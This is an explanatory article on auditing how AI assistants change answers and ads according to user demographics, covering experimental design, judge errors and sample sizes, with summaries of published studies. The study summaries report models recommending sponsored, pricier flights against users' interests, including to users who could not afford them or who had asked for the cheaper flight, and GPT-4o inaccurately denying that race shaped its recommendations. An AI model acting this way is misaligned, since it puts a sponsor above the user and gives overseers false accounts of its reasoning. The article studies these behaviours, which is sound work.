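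The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from one answer per group. Suppose the assistant recommends paid help in 30 percent of answers to 71-year-olds and 20 percent of answers to 31-year-olds. In a single pair of answers, the recommendation would go to the older user alone 24 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8), to the younger user alone 14 percent of the time, and to both or neither the remaining 62 percent of the time.

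Because an assistant's answers can vary even for one user, the auditor repeats each question many times, and the repeats can come from different accounts. If 40 accounts in a group each ask a question once, the auditor has 40 answers for that group. These are more useful than 40 answers from one account, which would all share that account's quirks. Asking twice in the same account is mainly useful in a pilot, to see how much answers vary for one user.

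Another problem is that the assistant stores the test questions in its memory. After a question about cheap laptops, it may infer that the user is short of money and recommend free legal advice when asked about the parking fine. By the 25th question, the profile contains the one fact the auditor chose and 24 conversations she didn't mean to include. If every account asked the questions in the same order, the groups would still be comparable, but she would measure the effect of age on the last question only after the other 24 had diluted it.

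The auditor should randomise the order of the questions, drawing a new order for each batch of accounts and using it for both groups in the batch. This spreads the carry-over across the questions without adding a difference between the groups, but it doesn't remove the carry-over. If age changes the answer to the first question, that answer may go into memory and affect the second, much like the feedback loop in a feed. Asking each account only one question and then discarding the account would avoid this, but it takes far more accounts. A compromise that needs no extra accounts is to analyse each account's first answer separately, since no earlier question can have affected it.

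Companies also change their models without telling users. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and found that 11 gave detectably different output. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of whether language models recommend a sponsored flight when their instructions mention the sponsor. The earlier figures implied that GPT-4o did so about 71 percent of the time, but Maier and colleagues got 45 percent. They think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. An auditor who tested the 71-year-olds in the first period and the 31-year-olds in the second could have mistaken this 26-point difference for an effect of age.

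Blocks solve this problem as they did for ads, if the auditor sends the same question from every account in a block at the same time. A company might still be testing two versions of a model on different accounts. Random assignment keeps this testing from systematically favouring one group, but the testing still makes the answers within an account more alike, so the auditor needs more accounts.

### Turning answers into a number

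Counting is easiest when a question asks for named options. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked chatbots for five options on each of nine topics, such as films and restaurants. For each set of 100 answers, they counted the different options, how often the five most common ones appeared, and calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the recommendations were spread. These numbers describe variety, so they can miss a profiling effect. If an assistant recommended one bank to every older user and a different bank to every younger one, both groups would have the same entropy. A better way to compare groups is to choose an option or category in advance and count how often each group gets it.

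Keyword counts can go wrong when an answer names a product to warn against it. Maier and colleagues counted promotions of payday lenders by searching for company names and phrases such as "payday loan", so advice to avoid such a loan counted as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated that the overcount was below 2 percent. But 30 replies are too few to show that, because even if none of them had been wrong, the true rate could have been nearly 10 percent.

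A person or a language model has to read each answer and judge whether it recommends paying for help. The judge should not know which group an answer came from. Even with the label hidden, the wording may reveal the group, as in "At 71, you might prefer…". The auditor can delete such phrases first, and should shuffle the answers so that the judge doesn't read one group before the other.

A model judge can also fail without anyone noticing. In an early version of their program, Maier and colleagues limited the judge to 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded every answer as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, whereas the earlier study implied about 65 percent. In another version, the judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors,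 and counted this as telling the user about them. The measured rate of concealment was 3 percent instead of about 96 percent. Maier and colleagues could trace these errors because they were able to compare their results with published figures. A new audit has no such figures, so the auditor needs to keep every raw answer and read some of them alongside the judge's verdicts.

The third way is to train a classifier to predict the group from the answers, as AdFisher did with ads. This needs no judge and no guess about what will differ. The auditor must split the data by account, not by answer. If some answers from an account are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier can learn to recognise the account, perhaps from a dog's name that the assistant keeps mentioning, and seem to detect an effect of age. AdFisher's split of 90 to 10 would also leave too little data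 for testing. With 40 accounts per group, the test set would have only eight accounts, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/70. Training on half the accounts and testing on the other half would be better.

### A significance test for free text

Several researchers have designed tests that compare two sets of answers directly. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) tests whether changing a prompt alters the meaning of the answers more than chance would.

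They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one. A separate model converts each answer to an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers a and b is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(a, b) = e(a) · e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖)

With k = 20, there are 190 pairs of answers to the original prompt. Their similarities show how much the answers vary by chance. Another 400 pairs combine an answer to the original prompt with an answer to the changed one. If the change made no difference, the similarities in the two sets of pairs should have about the same distribution. The test statistic ω is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

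Rauba and colleagues get a p-value from a permutation test, in which they repeatedly shuffle the 40 answers and recalculate ω each time. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not interchangeable.

The test was tried on nine language models by asking a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in a particular role. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, changed the answers significantly. The four other roles did so in five of the eight combinations of role and model. "Comedian", for example, gave an ω of 0.32 on GPT-4 (p < 0.001). The medical roles had values between 0.17 and 0.25, so an ω of 0.2 may be noise, and an auditor should always report the p-value with it.

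The test needs two changes to suit the experiment on age. It assumes that all the answers are independent, which is false when 25 of them come from one account, so the auditor should reshuffle whole accounts. She should also compare answers only with other answers to the same question, as Gao and colleagues do in their test for changed models. Their test statistic adds the average similarity within each of the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. They measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as a compressed or watermarked model.

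That measure would be a poor choice for an assistant that greets people by name. "Hi Maria" at the start of an answer shifts every later word out of position, so the test could report a large difference between answers that are otherwise identical. Embeddings can miss real differences, because two answers that recommend rival cameras in similar terms may have nearly the same embedding. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) lets the auditor set a tolerance for trivial differences, so the test responds only when behaviour scores differ by more than that.

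General tests like these can show that a profile changed the answers, but not what changed or whether the change matters. *You've Changed* (2025) comes a little closer to showing what changed by comparing one linguistic feature of the text at a time. For the question about paid help, counting the answers that recommend it is easier to defend. A general test is most useful for catching unexpected effects.

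### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss answers that do recommend paid help, and can flag answers that don't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes these errors by the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity q₀, the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

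θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If both figures are 90 percent in both groups, true rates of 30 and 20 percent become 34 and 26. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, just as wrong guesses about race shrank the gaps in ad delivery.

The errors are more dangerous when they differ between the groups. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent in both groups, and the judge catches 90 percent of real cases in both. Its specificity, however, is 95 percent for the younger group and 85 percent for the older one, perhaps because the assistant writes older users longer answers with more asides. The judge would then report rates of 22 percent and 30 percent, an eight-point gap that doesn't exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers who compare models not to assume that the same error rates apply to all of them, and researchers who compare groups of accounts should be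 equally cautious. Even small differences in style may matter, since *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that model judges can find bias in answers that differ only in spelling and punctuation.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a real example in which six language models scored 860 essays on four topics. Their average scores agreed with those of human raters at a level that researchers conventionally call "substantial" (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, and with hundreds of essays, these errors were enough to produce a significant result.

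Arawjo concludes that nobody should run significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. But the essays were on different topics, so their text differed from the start. In a randomised audit, if age has no effect on the answers, both groups' answers come from the same source, and a judge who sees only the text will make the same errors in both. Reshuffling accounts will then give a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, however bad the judge is. So a significant result shows that age changed the answers somehow, but the judge may have reacted to length or tone rather than to a change in the advice to pay for help.

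Arawjo's remedy, prediction-powered inference, has people score a random sample of the answers in each group. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

The full method also accounts for the uncertainty in the second term, which is estimated from a small sample. When people scored 30 essays per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). The correction can also reveal a real effect. In simulated data where the judge rewarded length, it changed the estimated difference from −0.08 points to +1.43, close to the true 1.5.

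A model judge saves less work than one might hope. In the essay example, the 30 human scores per topic plus all the model scores were about as useful as 47 human scores alone. Arawjo suggests using a judge only when there is too much to grade by hand. An audit with 2,000 short answers would take people about 33 hours to read at a minute each, so they could grade it without a judge.

### How many accounts?

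To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 20 percent at the 5 percent significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

It would be natural to conclude that 12 accounts per group are enough, since 12 × 25 = 300. But answers from one account tend to resemble each other. Let r be the correlation between two answers from the same account, after allowing for differences between the questions. With m answers per account, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

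design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. She needs 290 × 3.4 = 986 answers per group, which means 40 accounts.

If she stops at 12 accounts, her 300 answers carry only as much information as 88 independent ones. If she treats them as 300 separate users, she will get a significant result about 29 percent of the time when age makes no difference, instead of 5 percent. A correct test would find a real ten-point effect only about a third of the time. With a single account in each group and 300 answers from each, treating answers as users would raise the false-alarm rate to about 72 percent.

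Asking more questions per account would only slightly reduce the number of accounts she needs. With 100 questions she would still need 32 accounts per group, and no number of questions could bring that below 29. With five questions she would need 82 accounts per group, but she would collect fewer than half as many answers and much less would carry over in memory.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

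| Correlation within an account | Design effect | Accounts per group, with 25 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 96 |

A pilot can give a rough estimate, and it is safer to round up. Errors by the judge also raise the number of answers needed. If the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, detecting the smaller gap would take about 510 independent answers, or 70 accounts per group when r is 0.1.

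Even a large number of conversations cannot make up for having few accounts. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the first synthetic-account audit of ads in ChatGPT held more than 127,000 conversations from 91 accounts. If r were 0.1, a comparison between accounts would be only about as precise as one based on 900 independent conversations.

The simplest correct analysis reduces each account to one number, such as the share of its 25 answers that recommend paid help, and reshuffles the accounts' labels. *FDE-Bench* (2026) similarly compares two AI agents by grouping related tasks into 14 families and swapping the agents' results for a whole family at a time. This gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible arrangements, however many tasks each family has. An auditor can swap the accounts within each pair in the same way. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*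 (2026) describes a paired permutation test that combines a few human scores with many automatic ones, and an auditor who needs a model judge could probably adapt it to swap whole accounts.

### A protocol

1. Before collecting any data, write down the attribute and its two values, the route, the main outcome, and the smallest difference worth detecting.
2. Write about 25 questions that don't mention the attribute. Try them on a few spare accounts to estimate how common the outcome is and how alike the answers within an account are. Settle the scoring rules on these answers, and don't use them again.
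3. Calculate the number of accounts and open some extra ones. On X, about a quarter of the planned accounts never ran.
4. Give every account the same subscription, language, memory settings and location, unless one of these is the treatment.
5. Put the accounts into blocks and let a computer assign half of each block to each group at random.
6. Deliver the profile with messages that are identical except for the one value. Wait a day, or longer if the assistant updates its memory slowly.
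7. Ask each question once, in a new chat. Run all the accounts in a block at the same time and in the same order, and draw a new random order for each block.
8. Save every raw answer with the time, the settings and the model name on the screen.
9. After the last question, check what the assistant has stored about the user. Keep the account in the analysis whatever the result, and don't reuse it.
10. Delete phrases that reveal the group, shuffle the answers and score them blind. If a model does the scoring, have people score a random sample of at least 30 answers per group, and preferably many more, spread over as many accounts as possible. Report the judge's error rates for each group separately.
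11. Calculate one number per account, take the difference between the groups, and reshuffle the labels within blocks to get a p-value. Report the size of the difference with a confidence interval, and correct for any further outcomes tested.
12. If there is an effect, repeat the experiment with new accounts within days, before the company changes the model.
13. Publish the questions, profile messages, raw answers and code, along with the judge's exact version and prompt.

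## How much do assistants change their answers for different users?

Most published tests are simpler than the protocol above. Researchers send a question straight to a language model, add a sentence or two about the user, and start a new conversation each time. This takes little effort and keeps earlier questions from affecting later answers, but it tests the model rather than a finished assistant.

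### Sponsored flights for richer and poorer users

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions to favour three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699.

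The prompt also described the user as either privileged, with a job such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, or disadvantaged, with a job such as warehouse or fast-food worker. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, profile and reasoning setting. They picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not skew the results.

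All but five of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Privileged users got this recommendation more often on average, but the gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | Disadvantaged users | Privileged users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 97% | +62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 65% | +57 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 80% | about 86% | about +6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 27% | about 29% | +2 |
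| Average of all 23 | 48.6% | 64.1% | +15.5 |

The figures marked "about" follow from each model's overall rate. The paper gives contradictory figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The table uses the ones from the appendix, which are consistent with the paper's reported gap and its 37 percent overall rate. Three weaker models had a gap in the other direction, the largest being 9 points for Qwen-2.5 7B.

Reasoning before answering widened the gap between users. It raised the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users by 17.5 points (±10.4). The rate for disadvantaged users fell by 9.0 points (±10.5), which could be chance. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception because it never recommended the sponsored flight to either group when using extended thinking. Its overall rate of 28 percent comes from the runs without extended thinking.

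The two groups of users differ in their needs as well as their wealth. The privileged users mostly want to fly for pleasure, such as to a concert or on holiday, while the disadvantaged users have urgent obligations, such as a relative whose care has fallen through. A model could therefore be reacting to the hardship in the story rather than to the user's status.

A second version of the experiment gets closer to money itself. Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the website's commission, from 1 to 20 percent. They then fitted this model to the recommendations:

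log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The middle term is the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth. An extra $750 is 15 percent of $5,000 but under 0.4 percent of $200,000. A large β means the model protects users for whom the extra cost is a heavy burden, and a large γ means it responds to what the company earns. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded to the commission. With both terms on a common scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01.

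When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time on average.

Poorer users were not always better protected. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. Gemini 3 Pro still brought up the sponsored flight for 93 percent of privileged users and 66 percent of disadvantaged ones. Llama-4 Maverick, when it reasoned first, did so for 31 percent of privileged users and 53 percent of disadvantaged ones.

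Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves. Two rewordings made no significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on the exact wording. It shows how models behave under an instruction that a booking site could write, but it isn't evidence about any company's live ads.

### Does the gap repeat?

Maier and colleagues repeated this experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model with the profiles mixed at random, so each profile got only about 50 trials.

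Privileged users got the sponsored recommendation more often on all ten open models. If the profile made no difference, all ten gaps would go in the same direction only about once in 500 experiments. Three of the gaps, of 21 to 24 points, were significant on their own, but none would remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The results are therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size on any one model.

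The overall rate is even less reliable, because it depends on which model judges the replies. Of the same 1,000 replies from the open models, GPT-4o classified 47 percent as sponsored recommendations, a second model 65 percent and a third 71 percent.

Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. The match is probably a coincidence, because the original paper seems to report α as a probability, whereas 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69 percent. Maier and colleagues also treated the original α for GPT-4o as a log-odds when they took 71 percent as its original rate, so the apparent fall to 45 percent is uncertain too.

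Their test of stated wealth is more informative. With a commission of 1 percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15 percent of users with $500, 71 percent of those with $5,000 and 93 percent of those with $200,000. Most of the rise comes between the first two amounts, where the user becomes able to pay for the flight. Yet in the original experiment, where the model had to infer wealth from a job and a story, GPT-3.5 had a gap of −1 point. An auditor who tried only the job descriptions would have concluded that wealth doesn't affect the model's recommendations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a 2026 paper, examines this problem.

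A user's request can affect the answer far more than the user's identity. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the sponsored rate on the open models fell from 47 percent to 1 percent.

### A name swap that only OpenAI could run

Invented travellers may not resemble real users. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) worked at OpenAI, so they could use real users' prompts for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024 and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. The model received the name through ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions. They used only the first message of each chat, since a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

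GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers. It saw both without knowing which name had received which, and had to say whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Chance alone produces some pairs like that. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If both names get each meaning half the time, a random pair gives the woman education and the man engineering 25 percent of the time, and the reverse equally often. The measure is therefore a difference:

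net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

For the ECE prompt with two identical names, the difference is 25 − 25 = 0. With two different names, the answers differed, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" in the prompt. This is a good reason not to trust an audit that uses only one prompt.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was around 0.1 percent or lower in all six OpenAI models. It was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Names stored in memory had about twice the effect of names in custom instructions, so the effect again depended on how the model received the name. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

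These results describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. They also depend on the accuracy of the judge. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human raters for gender (0.86), less well for Black and white users (0.67) and poorly for Hispanic and white users (0.34), so the low figures for racial stereotypes deserve less confidence. Because the test changes only the user's name, it cannot detect whether ChatGPT responds to any differences in how women and men write.

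Outsiders could not repeat the test on the same data because the chats are private. But OpenAI published the format it uses to give the model a user's profile, so others can run the method on public collections of chats. They would not know how well those chats represent ChatGPT's users.

### Mentioning race and wanting it used

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models distinguish between users who want their identity taken into account and users who only reveal it incidentally. They sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models from that year, so the results describe older models. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave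 no indication of race.

The outcome was the average share of residents or students in the model's recommended places who were the same race as the user. Outright statements raised this share most. Details like the volunteering raised it less but consistently, even though the user had given no sign of wanting race to matter. Dialect had little effect on this measure.

The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. GPT-4o's answers about neighbourhoods for Black users are typical:

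| | Average Black share of recommended neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Request gave no clue about race | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o later denied that race had played a part | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o later said that it had | 35.6% |

The denials are wrong on average, because the figure in the second row is significantly higher than the one in the first. An auditor should therefore measure a trait's influence rather than ask the assistant about it.

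Users who gave no clues about themselves got recommendations that closely resembled those for white users, so removing every clue does not produce a neutral answer. White students got much the same list whether or not they mentioned race, while other students had to reveal more about themselves to get a list that fitted them.

### Facts the user never gave

So far the researchers decided what the model knew about the user. But models also fill in the gaps. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models just three facts about each of 150 fictional people, such as a job and a hobby, and set six tasks, from choosing a birthday present to describing the person's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about these people into four categories:

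- **Grounded:** it restates what the user said.
- **Reasonable:** it goes one common-sense step further.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on what people in that job or group are supposedly like.
- **Fabricated:** nothing supports it.

Between 35 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 49 percent (Qwen3-8B) of each model's claims fell into the last two categories. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. On a sample of 400 claims, the judge and a human agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was unsupported.

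These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because some of the tasks force a model to guess. Three facts are not enough to describe a stranger's flat, and 58 percent of the claims about homes were unsupported, compared with 27 percent for birthday presents. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer, the judge found only 1 to 5 percent of the inferences incorrect.

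Auditing becomes harder if the assistant saves invented details about users to memory. In a small pilot with two fictional people, GPT-5.5 had accumulated about 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation, a number inflated by the instruction to keep existing attributes. It also kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time. Two accounts that differ in one planted fact may soon differ in dozens of invented ones, and the assistant may be reacting to those instead of the planted fact.

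### Accuracy, refusals and advice

Some differences in answers would be hard to defend as personalisation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all gave less accurate answers to users who had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. These models are long out of date, so the finding needs retesting on current ones.

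*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that a user's stored history can lead an assistant to give a factual answer that suits the user but is wrong. Such errors may be unrelated to the user's demographic group, so comparing averages for men and women could miss them.

Refusals seem to be a minor problem. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found none in a small sample, in which GPT-4 and a LLaMA model answered 30 prompts for each of eight identity groups. In *HealMed* (2026), which compared languages rather than identities, GPT-4o declined 2 percent of medical questions in Zulu and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06 percent overall.

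The clearest recent evidence of unequal treatment comes from advice on job negotiations. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) ran two large audits of four models, asking for help on behalf of equally qualified men and women. The models recommended higher salary requests for men than for women. They steered men towards pay and promotion, and women towards flexible hours, childcare and well-being. Each answer could look sensible to the person who received it, so the problem is visible only when the answers are compared.

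### Which differences are wanted?

Ad auditors rarely have to ask whether users are worse off without personalization, because few people request targeted ads and a user who sees the same ads as everyone else loses little. An assistant, however, may be doing its job badly if it gives everyone the same answer.

Technical help is an easy case. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates a user's computer skills from how they write. Someone who asks how to decrypt ".locky" files after a ransomware attack gets a high score, and someone who writes that their PC wants money to free their files gets a low one. The second person presumably wants a simpler explanation. The system relies on what the user has shown, not on age or sex, and it can revise its estimate with the next message.

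An answer follows a **stated need** if it changes because of something the user asked for or said about their situation, and would change the same way for anyone who said it. It follows a **stereotype** if it changes because of the user's group, even though the user expressed no such need. It is **worse for one group** if that group gets less accurate, less complete or more costly advice for the same request. An answer can both follow a stereotype and be worse for one group.

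A single prompt can separate these if the auditor varies the need as well as the identity. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what salary to request for "specialist" jobs, fixing the city as Denver and the year as 2024 so that neither could explain a difference. An auditor could adapt this to an assistant with memory:

*I've been offered a job as a senior engineering specialist in Denver for $120,000. What should I ask for before I accept?*

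Half of the accounts have a stored memory that the user is a man, and half that the user is a woman. In half of each group, the question also includes the sentence "I have to collect my children at three every day." With 40 accounts per combination, that takes 160 accounts. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Stored in memory | Mentions collecting children | Answers suggesting flexible hours | Average salary to ask for |
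|---|---|---|---|
| Man | No | 10% | $135,000 |
| Woman | No | 30% | $131,000 |
| Man | Yes | 90% | $134,000 |
| Woman | Yes | 92% | $130,000 |

Mentioning children raises the share of answers about flexible hours by 80 percentage points for men and 62 for women, to about 90 percent for both. This change is appropriate because the assistant is responding to a stated need. Among users who didn't mention children, women are 20 points more likely to hear about flexible hours, which reflects a stereotype. The salary figure is $4,000 lower for women whether or not they mention children, so no stated need can explain the gap, and women who follow the advice will ask for less money.

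The auditor can check this reading against individual answers, using the categories from Sun and colleagues. For example, "Since you finish at three" is grounded if the user mentioned the school run, but telling a woman "You'll want time for your family" is a stereotype if she said nothing about a family.

The suggestion of flexible hours may be useful even when unprompted, because many women may want them. The auditor can test this by recruiting women who are looking for jobs and showing them both sets of answers without saying who received which. If they prefer the answers that went to men, the assistant served women worse. If they prefer the answers that went to women, the stereotype matched their preferences.

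### Where people reasonably disagree

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving models a demographic profile made their answers fit people's values better on average in five of seven models, but only by making the answers for members of a group more alike. This helps people who resemble the average of their group and hurts everyone else. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much weight one gives to the people who don't fit, and probably on the stakes, since a poor choice of neighbourhood can affect someone for years and a poor film recommendation only wastes an evening.

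People also disagree about what counts as a request. Kantharuban and colleagues treat "keep in mind, I am Black" as an invitation to use the information, which seems right within one conversation. It is less clear when an assistant remembers earlier conversations, because a user who mentions their race while asking about skin care may not want it to affect the answer to a question about universities six months later. The researchers would have models stay neutral unless the user wants personalisation, and always disclose when identity has affected an answer. Staying neutral is hard, since in their own results the supposedly neutral answer already suited white users best.

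*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models tend to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt, so less organised prompts tend to get less organised answers. A plain answer may be what a person with limited English needs, but it may also be a worse one, particularly if they wanted a cover letter.

Even the difference in sponsored flight recommendations is open to argument. A model that sends only the surgeon to the expensive airline at least spares the warehouse worker, who would suffer more from paying an extra $750. But the surgeon asked for advice in the same good faith and gets nothing for the extra money. Wu and colleagues point out that if assistants work like this, users will have a reason to pretend to be richer or poorer than they are.

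## What did the first synthetic-account audit of ads in ChatGPT find?

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa reported the first synthetic-account audit of those ads. According to the trade publication Communicate Online, accounts that represented people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, while race made no significant difference.

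The researchers stress that they cannot explain the income result. Several causes are possible, and they depend on how ChatGPT picks an ad.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

On 9 February, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was starting to test ads on logged-in adults in the US. Only users on the Free and low-cost Go plans see them, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in late March, and said on 11 August that ads had launched in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

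In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, from the first week of the test, an OpenAI spokesperson said that only some eligible Americans were included and that the rest would be added within several weeks. The reporter had asked ChatGPT about the missing ads, and OpenAI said that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

An advertiser can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations where an ad would be relevant. OpenAI uses them as a guide for matching, not as exact rules. A company that sells tents might enter "people planning a camping trip", and its ad could then appear below an answer about national parks. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how to write such hints, describes the next step as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual form of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a score for the ad's relevance, and the highest product wins. The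 winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance

Suppose the tent company bids $3 and its ad has a relevance of 0.9, while a bank bids $4 and its ad has a relevance of 0.5. The tent company wins because its bid times its relevance is 2.7, compared with 2.0 for the bank. It pays 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22.

Context hints describe the conversation rather than the user, but users can switch off ad personalisation in their settings, which implies that something besides the current message can affect which ad they see. OpenAI also has past chats, memories and an approximate location for many users, and an outsider cannot tell from the hints how much any of these affects the choice of ad.

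OpenAI's ad rules also keep changing. In the 11 August version of *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it would not show ads to under-18s or near topics such as health and politics during the test. A day later, Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI now allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

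One clear counterexample would refute a rule like "no ads near health". Search Engine Land reports a study that found ads on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64 percent in Google's AI Mode. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI broke its rule, because the study might count a question about vitamins as healthcare when OpenAI does not, and the rule in force depends on the date. An auditor should therefore save the current policy along with the ads.

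### What the audit measured

At the University of Pennsylvania, Lurie has worked with Metaxa and Friedler on civil-rights audits of AI systems, and the study's focus on income and race fits that work. The team built 91 accounts to represent users from different income and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

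Each account averaged about 1,400 conversations and 40 ads, or roughly three ads per hundred conversations. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57 percent of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and ChatGPT kept them clearly separate from its answers.

Lurie and colleagues report the income effect as an odds ratio of 0.98 for every additional $1,000 of median household income. The odds of an ad are the probability that one appears divided by the probability that none does. So each extra $1,000 multiplies the odds by 0.98, which sounds negligible but compounds. Over $50,000 the odds are multiplied by

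0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The table shows what this would mean if the poorest accounts got an ad in 4 percent of their conversations (an invented starting point).

| Extra median income | Odds multiplied by | Conversations with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 4.0% |
| $10,000 | 0.82 | 3.3% |
| $25,000 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.13 | 0.5% |

These figures are approximate. An odds ratio that rounds to 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, which gives a multiplier between 0.28 and 0.47 over $50,000. Using a single odds ratio also means assuming that a $10,000 increase has the same effect at $40,000 as at $140,000. If most of the effect came from the poorest neighbourhoods, the last row of the table would be badly wrong.

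### Are 91 accounts enough?

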